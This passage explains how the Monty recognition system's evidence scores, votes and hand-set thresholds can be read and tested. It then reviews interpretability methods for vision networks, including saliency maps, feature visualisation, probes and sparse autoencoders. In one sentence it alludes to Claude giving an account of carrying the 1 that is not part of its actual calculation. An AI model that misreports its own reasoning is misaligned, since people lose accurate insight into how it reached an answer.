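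chosen point i* = argmaxᵢ { minⱼ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖ }

The a's are points on the leading object and the b's are points on its rival. In the example, the walls of the mug and the can coincide, so the distance there is about zero. The sensor goes to the outermost point of the handle, which is 3 centimetres from the nearest part of the can. A similar calculation can compare the two most likely orientations of a single object. Monty does this only after a minimum number of steps and once the evidence value is high enough, so a real goal state would probably come later than the third observation.

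The formula uses only points on the leading object, so the order of the list affects where the sensor goes. If the can had still been ahead, Monty would have searched the can's points, found that the centre of the lid was almost 4 centimetres from the mug's rim, and sent the sensor to the top.

A developer can use goal states to see why the camera moved where it did, which is hard to explain in many systems. The developer can read the two hypotheses, the chosen point and the distance that decided the choice. Many of Monty's movements have a less interesting explanation, though. Between goal states, the eye-like version moves at random over the visible surface, and the finger-like version follows prominent curves such as a rim.

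A developer may be able to read why Monty looked somewhere even when the look doesn't help. Suppose the object is a can, but Monty's leading hypothesis is a mug. Monty sends the sensor to where the handle should be and finds nothing there. A person would take this as strong evidence against the mug, but Monty currently doesn't process the absence of a surface, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Use Out of Model Movements*, so the mug's score doesn't fall. The page gives the example of the numerals 1 and 7. When the object is a 1, Monty can look for the upper bar of the 7 and find nothing, without gaining any evidence against the 7. The sensor could still distinguish the can from the mug by finding the can's lid, but the 1 has no extra part to find. The record of hypotheses would at least let a developer spot this fault, because the log would show the look and no change in the scores.

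### Votes between learning modules

With several sensors and learning modules, Monty can compare views of different parts of an object at once. After each observation, a learning module sends its hypotheses and their scores to the modules connected to it. It first rescales its scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1, and it may send only the hypotheses whose rescaled scores are above a threshold such as 0.8.

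A module at the rim can't use a guess about the handle directly, because the two sensors are in different places. Monty rotates the offset between the sensors to fit each incoming guess's orientation, then shifts the guess by that offset. In the invented example, suppose the first sensor is still high on the front wall after two observations, and a second sensor is on the handle. The second module's best hypothesis is the mug right way up at (7, 0, 5.5), and it sends this with a vote of 1. The shift from the second sensor to the first is 7 left, 4 forward and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 up, which gives (0, −4, 8), the same sensor location as in the first module's leading hypothesis.

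The receiving module adds the average of nearby votes to the hypothesis's evidence value, giving closer votes more weight. In this example, the evidence for the upright mug would rise from 2.5 to as much as 3.5. If the other hypotheses got no votes, they would all fall below the new cut-off of 2.8, and the first module would identify the mug and its orientation without moving. Two modules that have each sensed part of a mug reinforce each other in this way only if they also agree on where the mug is and how it is turned.

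The method assumes that both modules use the same zero point and orientation for their models of the mug. In *About reference frames*, Knudstrup explains that this is basically guaranteed if the modules learn the object at the same time. The designers have not settled on the method. In a recorded meeting, *Review of Reference Frame Transforms in Monty* (2025), the Thousand Brains Project team discusses problems with sharing locations and a proposal to vote on the objects' centres instead.

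Votes make an evidence value harder to interpret. A score of 3.5 might come entirely from one sensor's observations or partly from another module's votes, and the total doesn't show which. The rescaling also hides how much evidence the sending module had. Its top hypothesis is sent with a score of 1 whether the module has made 50 observations or two, a deliberate choice that keeps modules with more observations from dominating the rest. Because modules vote at every step using scores that already include earlier votes, an observation can go to a neighbouring module and come back as further support. To explain a score in a system with many modules, a developer would need a log that kept each module's own observations separate from the votes.

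### Whether the scores decide the answer

Monty's object models and hypotheses largely do produce its output, because its answer is the hypothesis with the highest evidence value. If another hypothesis scored higher, the answer would change. The scores are the decision variable, so they are part of the calculation itself, unlike Claude's account of carrying the 1. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want this tested, but anyone can do much of the testing by reading the code.

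The additive rule also lets a developer split the gap between any two hypotheses into exact contributions, as long as there are no votes and the default settings are used. In the example, the mug beat the right-way-up can by 3.1 points. The first observation contributed −0.1, the second 0.5 and the third 2.7. The third figure splits again into 1.7 for finding a handle where the mug has one and 1.0 for the can having nothing there. So "Monty chose the mug mainly because of the handle" is a faithful explanation that can be quantified. Methods that divide a deep network's output among its inputs usually have to approximate, or make assumptions about what the network would have done without each input.

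This calculation needs the score from every step. The final list has only the totals, and a total of 2.4 could come from two good matches or from many good and bad ones. To save computation, Monty also doesn't update hypotheses that fall too far below the leading one, so a low score may be twenty observations out of date.

Monty gives each object the score of its best hypothesis. If the can had 500 hypotheses at 4.1 and the mug had one at 4.2, Monty would rank the mug first, whereas a method that calculated the probability of each object would add up the support across all 500. Someone reading the list of hypotheses has to know this, or they may see that most are for the can and wrongly expect Monty to choose it.

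The evidence also depends on the sensor module and the stopping rule, which are outside the list. The sensor module determines what enters a message, and an error in its estimate of the surface's direction looks the same in the message as a correct estimate. The stopping rule determines when the comparison ends. If Monty had stopped after the first observation in the example, it would have reported a soup can.

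### Scores without a scale

An evidence value of 4.2 for the mug doesn't correspond to any particular probability, nor does it mean that the mug is four times as likely as an object with a score of 1.05. The documentation says the value expresses "the likelihood" of a hypothesis, which is true only in the everyday sense of the word. Leadholm and colleagues more carefully call the scores a proxy for a distribution over the possible objects and poses, and compare Monty's method to a particle filter, a robotics method that tracks many weighted guesses. Unlike the weights in a standard particle filter, which are scaled to add up to 1, Monty's scores can add up to anything.

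Monty's scores give a meaningful ranking of the hypotheses, and the gaps between scores can be compared within a run, but converting the scores to probabilities would give percentages that depend on the scale the designers chose. Adding scores resembles a standard calculation in statistics, which adds the logarithms of probabilities and converts the totals back at the end. Applying that conversion to the four final scores in the example gives a probability of 87% that the object is the mug right way up. But nobody measured how often a real mug produces a shape score of 0.9, and the range from −1 to 1 is a design choice. If the designers had doubled every score, Monty would have ranked the hypotheses in the same order and stopped at the same moment, but the conversion would give 99%.

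The running total also grows with repeated observations, even when they add almost no new information. If the sensor stays on a bare stretch of wall, for example, every hypothesis that expects a wall keeps gaining points. The Thousand Brains Project's *Improve Bounded Evidence Performance* describes a related problem that arises once Monty can add hypotheses partway through. Scores then partly reflect age, because older hypotheses have had more time to collect points, and they may stay ahead of a newer one that fits the recent observations better.

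The obvious fix is to give past evidence less weight. If the weights on old and new evidence add up to 1, scores stay between −1 and 2, and a reader can easily tell a good score from a bad one. But Monty then loses earlier evidence. With equal weights, the contribution from the handle halves with each new observation and is almost gone after five more. The designers suggest making Monty return regularly to distinctive parts, but they call this an open problem. For now, both weights are 1 by default, so old evidence keeps its full weight and the total grows without limit.

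### Thresholds set by hand

People choose several of the numbers on which Monty's decisions depend:

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Search radius | How near a stored point must be to count |
| Feature tolerance | How different a colour can be and still add evidence |
| Feature weights | How much colour counts compared with, say, curvature |
| Stopping threshold | How far ahead the leader must be |
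| Update threshold | Which hypotheses Monty keeps scoring |
| Vote threshold | Which hypotheses a module sends to others |

Anyone can read these values in a configuration file, unlike most of what determines a deep network's output, but their effects are harder to see. In the example, the outermost part of the handle is 3 centimetres from the mug's wall. With a search radius a little over 3 centimetres (ignoring the flattening of the search region), Monty would have found the can's wall when it searched for a handle. That wall faces the right way and curves in the right direction, so the can's score would have risen instead of falling by one. The upside-down mug would have gained almost as much as the correct hypothesis and finished at about 4.1 against 4.2. The handle would have done little to distinguish the hypotheses, yet every stored point would still have looked sensible in a plot.

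The stopping threshold can matter just as much. Suppose one hypothesis gains 1.7 at every step and its rival gains 1.5. The gap grows without limit, but the rival always has about 88% of the leader's score. If Monty required a 20% lead, it would never choose between them, while with a 10% lead it would stop almost at once. If it required a fixed lead of 2 points, it would stop after about ten steps. None of these choices is more correct than the others in general. Leadholm and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and speed, and they kept the same stopping threshold across their evaluations.

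To investigate a wrong answer, a developer therefore has to examine the settings as well as the models and scores. If Monty identifies a mug as a soup can, the stored model of the mug may be missing the handle, the first observation may have been poor, or the search radius may be too large. The developer can use the record to test each explanation by changing one thing and rerunning the same observations.

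## What has been found by looking inside Monty

The mug and soup can example used four hypotheses with invented scores. Leadholm and colleagues recorded real scores, thousands at a time, while Monty explored the 77 household objects in YCB, a standard research collection. They presented each object alone in a simulated scene. Monty had learned all 77 beforehand and had to name each object and report its orientation. A wider camera view helped place the sensor at the start and return it if it slid off the object, but the learning module never received that view.

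### A red mug, step by step

In one attempt, the sensor landed on the handle of a red mug, made a large movement to the rim and returned to the handle. Leadholm and colleagues plotted the evidence for locations on three of the stored objects, including the mug. The values were fairly even at first. After a few movements, they had dropped for the wrong objects, and the leading hypothesis placed the sensor at about the right location on the mug.

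The paper uses this trace to argue that Monty relies on how an object's parts are arranged. Each patch the sensor observed was red and either curved or flat, which would fit a bowl equally well, so only the movements between patches ruled the bowl out. This follows from the scoring rule, but it would also be easy to test by giving Monty the same patches with the movements shuffled. Recognition accuracy should then drop sharply.

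A trace of one successful attempt, picked by Monty's developers, is weak evidence that such traces help anyone. A trace of a failed attempt would be more informative, because a reader could check whether the correct hypothesis was ever on the list and, if so, at which step it fell behind. Monty's recognition tests produced several hundred failures to choose from.

### Which objects score alike

Evidence values also show which objects Monty treats as similar. When the sensor explores a fork, the stored knife may collect nearly as much evidence as the fork, while the cracker box collects far less. Leadholm and colleagues collected these values for ten objects and used a clustering method that builds a tree by joining the most similar items first. The tree's three main branches were cutlery, boxes and cups.

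Three cups of similar size without handles were closer to each other than to the mug. One of those cups and the sugar box were both mostly yellow but ended up far apart, so colour didn't explain the result.

The authors had picked the ten objects because people would sort them into those three groups, and the groups differ in size and proportions as well as in any subtler features. Simple measurements of the objects could probably have separated them. Monty's scoring rule also favours shape by design, so a working system should produce roughly this grouping. A harder test would be whether the tree predicts Monty's mistakes, for example whether Monty, when it misnames a cup, names the nearest cup on the tree. If the tree passed, developers could use it to list the objects most likely to cause confusion, which they can't do from a plot of a single object model.

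### Orientations that stay tied

An unlabeled can looks the same at every rotation about its axis, so those orientations stay equally well supported. In these experiments, Monty classified equally supported orientations as symmetric after five steps with hardly any change.

Leadholm and colleagues checked whether the tied orientations were symmetric by rotating a copy of Monty's stored model to each one and measuring the Chamfer distance between the copies, which is the average distance from a point in one copy to its nearest neighbour in the other. The distance is close to zero if the copies coincide. They ran the check on all 77 objects, each in five orientations that Monty had not learned, with noise added to the sensor readings. The tied orientations had low Chamfer distances even when the angle between them was large, whereas random orientations had high ones.

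So Monty's ties mostly reflect the object's shape, which is a finding about what the hypotheses mean. But the check compares copies of Monty's own model, so if Monty never stored the mug's handle, the model would look symmetric and pass. The check also averages over points, so it can miss a small part that is out of place. Suppose a mug's model has 2,000 points, 100 of them on the handle, and someone turns it by 180 degrees so that the walls coincide. If the handle's points are then 2 centimetres from their nearest neighbours on average, the Chamfer distance is only about 1 millimetre, although the handle is on the wrong side. Five steps is also a short time, and a sensor that stayed on a bare stretch of wall throughout could leave orientations tied that a look at the handle would separate.

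This affects how to read Monty's rotation errors. When Monty classifies an object as symmetric, the reported error is for whichever tied orientation is closest to the truth, even if another one was leading. That is fair for a plain can but would be generous for a mug that Monty had wrongly classified as symmetric.

### The fork and the spoon

In another recorded episode, the finger-like version of Monty moved along the handle of a spoon. Monty's stored model of a fork has a similar handle, so the evidence for the two objects was similar. The learning module then proposed a goal state at the point where its models of the two differ most, and the sensor jumped there. At that step, the evidence for the spoon rose relative to the evidence for the fork. The same thing happened in a second episode, in which Monty had to distinguish between two orientations of one mug.

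These episodes are better evidence than the red mug case because the hypotheses were recorded before the result. Anyone who read the two leading ones could have predicted where the sensor would go and how the scores would change when it got there.

However, they are not typical of how Monty gets its answers. With goal states switched on, accuracy was 96.4% rather than 95.6%, and the median number of steps to an answer was 28 rather than 30. The tests used 77 objects in five orientations each, so the difference in accuracy is about three attempts out of 385. The finger-like sensor already follows rims and handles without consulting any object model, and this seems to be enough to find most of the useful places. The authors expect deliberate movements to matter more on harder tasks. They also point out that the simulator moves the sensor straight to its target, so Monty doesn't have to steer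 a real arm around the object.

### Recognition as a test of the readings

The inspections suggest that Monty goes mainly by overall shape and works out orientation from what it senses. If so, small errors in the readings and unfamiliar orientations should do little harm, and a change of colour should do less harm than it would to a system that relied on colour. Leadholm and colleagues tested all three, this time with the eye-like version of Monty and with goal states on:

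| Condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned orientations, no noise | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new orientations and everything blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise randomly shifted each sensed location, typically by about 2 millimetres along each axis, tilted the sensed surface directions by around 2 degrees, and disturbed hue and curvature. Location errors had little effect because most of them cancel in the dead reckoning, as they do in training. The sensor's estimated position on the object is off only by the first error and the latest one, so the estimate is no less accurate after 50 steps than after two.

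The new orientations were random, 14 for each object, and none came from training. Monty coped because it calculates orientations instead of recalling them.

The paper describes the effect of noise and new orientations as minimal, but that depends on the measure. When the two were combined, accuracy fell by about ten points, while the share of wrong answers rose more than eightfold, from 1.4% to 11.9%. With 14 orientations of 77 objects, that is an increase from about 15 errors to about 128. The readings correctly predict that Monty will still recognize most objects under these changes. They don't explain the extra hundred or so errors, but published traces of a few of them might.

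Another set of tests varied how much of each object Monty had stored. The sensor stayed in one position, so after a single training view the model contained at most one side of the object. Monty still named about half the objects correctly in new orientations, where guessing would have given 1.3%. That is better than a person would expect after plotting the model and seeing that a side was missing. Leadholm and colleagues attribute the result partly to symmetry, since the far side of a box or a can often resembles the near side. After eight views, accuracy was 88%, but the average rotation error was still 46 degrees. A vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images learned to name the objects from about as few views as Monty, but did much worse on orientation. One trained from scratch named about 30% correctly after a single view.

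### Everything turned blue

For the last condition in the table, Leadholm and colleagues kept the noise and the new orientations but replaced every colour reading with the same intense blue. This lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points from the 88.1% achieved with noise and new orientations alone, adding roughly 160 errors.

They rightly take the remaining 73.1% as a sign that Monty relies on shape. Many of these objects would be hard for a person to tell apart without colour or markings. But the 15-point drop still needs explaining, because a colour that doesn't match isn't supposed to count against a hypothesis.

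One explanation is that colour points for one hypothesis put the others further behind, a side effect the Thousand Brains Project concedes in its documentation. Suppose the object is a red mug that now looks blue, and Monty has also stored a blue pitcher. With invented numbers, the correct hypothesis might get 0.9 per step for shape and nothing for colour, while the pitcher's best hypothesis might get only 0.3 for shape but 0.8 for colour. Monty would then wrongly choose the pitcher, by 1.1 to 0.9, because of its undeserved colour points.

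The other explanation is that Monty lost information. Suppose Monty has stored two cups of the same shape and size, one red and one green. Normally, the red cup gets extra points when the object is red. When everything is blue, both cups get 0.9 for shape and nothing for colour, so Monty's choice between them depends on noise. No hypothesis gets undeserved points, and any system that had been using colour would have the same problem, whatever its scoring method.

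Lost information and undeserved points would both lower accuracy, so the 15-point drop can't distinguish them. Replaying the same locations and surface readings with colour left out of the scoring could. That would remove the same information as the blue did, without giving any stored object undeserved points. If accuracy stayed near 73%, lost information would explain the drop. If it rose towards 88%, undeserved points would explain it, and a result in between would give the share of each. The replay should use a fixed number of steps, because leaving out colour lowers all the totals and so changes when Monty stops.

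A developer could go some way towards telling these two explanations apart using the logs of the blue run, without a new experiment. If the first is right, the wrong answers should mostly be objects with a lot of stored blue, and their lead should come from colour points. If the second is right, they should be objects with nearly the same shape as the correct one. Because Monty's scores are additive, the developer could check this by counting, which is the kind of diagnosis its designers say the system allows. The paper gives the accuracy and rotation error for the blue condition but doesn't report these counts.

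The documentation suggests two fixes. Each stored point could hold several possible colours or a range of them. Alternatively, Monty could keep one model of an object's shape and attach any number of colour maps to it, much as computer graphics wraps different images around one solid. Either would let Monty recognise a blue mug as a mug, provided it had learned that mugs can be blue.

### Replaying a run

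This kind of counting used to require a custom script. In a forum post, the Thousand Brains Project announced tbp.plot, a free set of interactive tools that display an experiment's detailed log in three dimensions. A user can move back and forth through the steps of an attempt and watch the hypotheses change, within one attempt or from one to the next. The tools also display reference frames and the conditions that ended an attempt. According to the post, they can be used in debugging to work out why the sensor moved as it did and to track down odd behaviour in a single attempt.

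The project's December 2025 demonstration explains these plots, including hypotheses on the wrong objects. It also shows Monty discarding weak hypotheses and sampling new ones partway through an attempt. This makes a plot over time more useful than a list printed at the end, which would omit the discarded hypotheses.

If Monty misidentified a mug as a pitcher, a developer could go to the step where the pitcher hypothesis overtook the mug hypothesis, select both, and see where on each object Monty had placed the sensor. Whether developers find faults faster this way is unknown, because neither the work on the tool nor the inspections by Leadholm and colleagues included a comparison group, such as developers who had to explain the same failures from the final answers alone.

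### Characters that failed when rotated

We can learn more about diagnosis from an outside user's failure than from the developers' successes. The forum thread *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests* (Park, 2026) describes an undergraduate researcher's test of Monty on upright and rotated characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets. Monty recognised the upright characters in about four steps and got every rotated one wrong.

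Viviane Clay, one of Monty's developers, replied that Park had used an unusual value for the starting orientations setting. With a standard value, some angles worked, but others, such as 45, 225 and 270 degrees, did not. Park suspected that rotating the images had left jagged edges, while Clay suspected that the sensor's path no longer lined up with the rotated image and suggested plotting one over the other. Park rewrote the rotation code and confirmed that the path and image now lined up. In the next run, with characters turned in steps of 45 degrees, Monty named seven of nine correctly.

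With steps of 15 degrees, Monty got only eight out of 25 right. Park again blamed the pixels. Clay suggested instead that Park's setting creates starting orientations only at 45-degree intervals, so Monty has no correct hypothesis to find for a character turned by 15 degrees.

The log that Park posted fits Clay's explanation well, though not completely. Monty recognized six of the nine characters at multiples of 45 degrees, and two of the 16 at other angles. One column of the log shows that every orientation it reported was a multiple of 45 degrees. But each angle came with a different character, so some of the gap could be due to harder characters. Monty also failed to recognize the characters turned by 90 and 270 degrees in both runs, although it tried those angles and a quarter turn should barely disturb the pixels. Clay advised letting Monty calculate orientations from the first observation,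 as the developers normally do, and the thread ends without further results.

The rotation errors in the same log are also misleading. In the 45-degree run, Monty reported the right orientation for the five rotated characters it named correctly. For a character turned by 45 degrees, for example, it reported a rotation of 45 degrees about the axis perpendicular to the page. Yet the log gives errors of between 45 and 180 degrees for these characters, because the record of the true orientation was still set to zero and the software compared Monty's answers with an unrotated character. Someone who trusted the logged error over the reported orientation would have looked for a fault in the wrong place.

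Park and Clay drew different conclusions from the same log, and Clay's depended on knowing the code. The faults they identified were in a setting, in the program that supplied the images, and in the list of orientations to try, not in any stored model. The log helped mainly by narrowing down where to look. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset* describes Monty's ability to generalise on handwriting as "not great", because people write the same letter in quite different shapes and Monty stores each letter as a single rigid model.

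A second outside user did better, finding the cause of a problem without help. In the thread *Monty on the MNIST dataset*, the user described training Monty several times on the same image of a handwritten digit, without labels, and noticing that the stored models differed. The object's rotation and its location relative to the body had stayed constant from one training step to the next, but the location on the model had changed, and the user identified that variable as the cause. Two training runs of a deep network normally end with different weights, so a difference of this kind would not have looked like a fault there.

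### Several objects, and ultrasound

All the recognition figures from Leadholm and colleagues are for single objects. If a mug stands next to a bowl, the sensor can slide from the mug to the bowl while the mug's hypotheses keep the points they have collected. A reader would see a high score for the mug and could not tell from the total that it was out of date. To address this, the developers sample new hypotheses in bursts during an attempt. In March 2026, the Thousand Brains Project released a presentation on using this method in scenes with several objects.

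A presentation on medical ultrasound followed in April. Ultrasound suits Monty in one respect, because the operator moves a probe over the body and sees only a slice at a time. The Thousand Brains Project's *Improve Monty's Performance on Ultrasound* calls good performance with little training data a major open challenge, and gives no accuracy figures. One improvement it proposes is to the software that processes the images before any data reaches Monty. This software determines what counts as a surface and where it lies. If it traced the edge of a shadow instead of the edge of an organ, Monty would still store each point with a location and an orientation, and a plot of the points could look reasonable.

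## How researchers read deep vision networks

Researchers who want to read a vision transformer the way a developer reads Monty's log have several tools. Suppose they try the main ones on the same photograph, which a network has labelled "coffee mug". It shows a red mug on a desk with its handle pointing to the right, and a second red mug further back.

### Saliency maps

To make a saliency map, the kind of highlighted picture that Rudin criticised, researchers put in the network, the photograph and a label, and get back an image of the same size in which bright areas are influential pixels. The simplest version is the gradient:

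E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values and S is the score for "coffee mug". The gradient for each pixel is the rate at which the score would change as that pixel's value changed. If the map is bright on the handle and dark on the desk, small changes to the handle's pixels would affect the score most.

Raw gradients look noisy, so researchers devised variants. Grad-CAM takes gradients at one of the network's last layers instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards from the score and produces crisp outlines. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

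Researchers can answer a similar question about Monty by checking its log, which records how many points each observation added to each hypothesis. But the log starts with the sensor module's message, which leaves out most of the information in the patch. Unlike a saliency map, Monty's records don't go back to the raw pixels.

The maps' crisp outlines turned out to be a bad sign. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should degrade as the weights are replaced. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until over 95% of the labels were memorised, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

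Plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation showed no change in the first test even when every weight was random, and its pictures looked much like those from an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone could easily mistake a neat outline of our mug in such a map for an explanation of the network, when it is mostly an outline of the photograph.

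Researchers now run this check on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer designed to give patch-level explanations, finds that the maps change a lot when the weights change, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

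### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation needs no photograph. It takes in a network and one of its units, starts from random noise, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation:

x* = argmaxₓ a(x)

The output is a synthetic image that activates the unit very strongly. For the unit that scores "coffee mug", the image might be a jumble of rims and handles.

Feature visualisation searches for the inputs that would score highest as a mug, some of which might not be mugs. Monty's records don't include these inputs, and the nearest equivalent is a plot of its stored model of a mug.

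In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether these images show how a network handles ordinary photographs. If the synthetic mug captures what the network responds to in mugs, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of mugs do. They compared the activations at every layer of Inception-V1, an older image classifier. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored about 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

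Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, someone who knows which inputs produce the highest and lowest activation can't reliably predict even which of the two a new image's activation will be closer to. A person with access to the network can alter it so that the visualisations show unrelated pictures while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. The researchers still recommend visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a theory about it.

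Single units are hard to visualise because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so newer methods look for patterns across many units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two strategies. Researchers can pick a concept and look for it in the network, as with probes, or they can break the network's activity into parts and then work out what each part stands for, as with sparse autoencoders.

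### Probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether layer 6 of a vision transformer encodes which side a mug's handle is on. They collect a few thousand photographs of mugs, label each one "left" or "right", run them through the network and save the activations h. Then they train a small model on those activations while the network's own weights stay fixed:

p(right) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and training determines w and b. For our photograph, the probe might return 0.97. Its accuracy on photographs not used in training is more important.

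Researchers have to compare that accuracy with a baseline, because if 73% of the handles are on the right, a probe that always predicts "right" scores 73%. They also have to use a simple probe or compare several kinds, because a powerful probe could compute the handle's side itself from more basic information in the network.

Monty's leading hypothesis includes the mug's orientation, so researchers can look it up directly. They can also probe a deep network for properties that Monty has no slot for, such as whether the mug is in shadow. But a probe can only find properties that someone has labeled, and a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the network may hold it in a form that the probe can't read.

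### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept to start from. It takes in the activation h of one patch, say the 768 numbers for the patch on the mug's handle, and rewrites it as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder decides how much of each direction to use:

z = max(0, W_enc(h − b) + c)

Each entry of z is a code, the amount of one dictionary item, and the max function sets negative amounts to zero. The decoder then adds the items back together, where dₖ is the direction of item k:

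ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using a lot of the dictionary, which pushes most codes to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions. Some versions drop the right-hand term and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest codes.

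The output for the handle patch is a list of items with amounts, such as item 4,112 at 3.1 and item 290 at 1.7 (invented numbers). Researchers treat each item as a network feature and name it by looking at the images that activate it most. If item 4,112 activates most on the handles of jugs, teapots and suitcases, they might call it "handle". *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method in which a person first selects a patch, then uses the autoencoder to find similar examples in other images.

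The length of the list depends on the design. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allowed eight active items per patch from a dictionary of 32,000, which still gives about 2,000 active items for one photograph. One set of autoencoders in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) used 552 items per patch on average, or about 142,000 for one photograph, when the layer itself holds only about 197,000 numbers.

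A person can look up what Monty sensed at one spot on an object's handle, but can't learn from Monty's records which categories a system forms by itself, because Monty's designers chose in advance which features it would sense.

### Changing an activation and watching the output

A causal intervention takes in a network, an image and a change to make. The researcher runs the photograph as far as some layer, alters the activations there, lets the remaining layers finish, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. To remove one network feature, for instance, the researcher subtracts its share from every patch. If g stands for the later layers, then leaving out a scaling constant:

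effect = g(h − zₖdₖ) − g(h)

If removing the "handle" direction lowers the score for "coffee mug" and raises the score for "bowl", the network used that direction to label this photograph. Researchers can also swap in activations from another image or shuffle activations between patches.

A developer can get the handle's contribution from Monty's log by subtraction. But the log of one run doesn't show what Monty would have answered if its model of the mug had no handle. To find that out, the developer has to delete the handle's points from the model and run Monty again, which is also an intervention.

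An intervention on a network, such as subtracting a direction, may produce activations that no photograph would cause. The output may then reflect how the network responds to damage rather than how it normally processes images. Smaller or more natural changes reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### Training the dictionary twice

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that retraining an autoencoder produces a different dictionary, even when only the random starting point changes. A dictionary that described the network should come out much the same each time. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this for vision by running the same training four times on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled pictures. They matched the items of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the similarity of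 the pairs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A common type of autoencoder scored 0.54. They interpreted this as roughly half the items surviving and half being new, though the same average could also mean that most items had shifted somewhat.

To fix this, they kept every dictionary item close to a weighted average of real activations. This raised the agreement to 0.93 and hardly affected reconstruction. However, Li notes that Brzozowski and Chung later traced this stability to how training starts and to the measure of agreement. The published code makes that plausible, because it starts each item on one of a fixed set of typical activations, so runs that share the set begin with the same dictionary.

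Two dictionary features can also point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image, so Li compared the effects of removing them. He took a feature from one dictionary, removed it from the network, and recorded how the network's output changed on 500 images. Then he did the same with its closest match in a dictionary trained from another random start. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. He ran the test on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

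| Network and layer | Dictionary size | Pairs with the same effect | Network features with the same effect in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

If a researcher removed a random feature from layer 6 of DINOv2 and reported the effect, a colleague with a retrained dictionary would have about a one in eight chance of finding a matching feature whose removal had the same effect. Smaller dictionaries seem more repeatable. At layer 11, the share of features with such a match was 41% in a dictionary of 6,144 features and 70% in one half that size.

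The failures might occur because the second dictionary splits "handle" into several items, so no single partner could match it. Li tested this by replacing the single partner with a weighted mixture of the whole second dictionary. At layer 6, this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345.

No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners. These controls show that a pair is very unlikely to pass by luck, but not that the network features that pass mean anything to a person, since a random direction among hundreds of dimensions had little chance of lining up with anything. Li also trained on only 4,000 images, while the archetypal experiments used more than a million, and dictionaries might agree better with more data.

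### Missing items and patterns from nowhere

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* finds that features in one autoencoder's dictionary with no match in another's are often quite interpretable, which suggests that any single training run misses some of what the network represents.

Fel and colleagues checked whether dictionaries were missing directions that a network is known to use. An image classifier's last layer has one direction for each label, such as "coffee mug", and they searched each dictionary for the item closest to each of these directions. For a vision transformer, the average agreement was 0.13 with a standard dictionary of 512 items and 0.29 with one of 32,000, while their own version reached 0.50. For another network, ConvNeXt, the average stayed at about 0.17 however large the standard dictionary was. These figures probably overstate how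 much the dictionaries miss, because a dictionary could represent "coffee mug" by combining items for handle, rim and glaze without having one item that matches the label.

Synthetic data avoids this problem because researchers know which features produced it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) generated activations from a list of features and tested four autoencoder designs. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly the wrong features.

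Sparse autoencoders can also find plausible features in untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies them to networks with random weights and gets interpretability scores surprisingly close to those for trained networks. One explanation the paper considers is that the inputs already have structure, which a random network largely preserves. In our photograph, patches of red glaze resemble each other before any network processes them, so an autoencoder could produce a feature that a person would correctly call "red" even if the network had learned nothing. The scoring method comes from work on language models, and results for vision networks may differ.

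Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network, freezing either its directions or its pattern of activity at random values. These partly random versions scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on reading out known properties (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Li's removal test did distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones, so the problem may lie partly in the usual scores.

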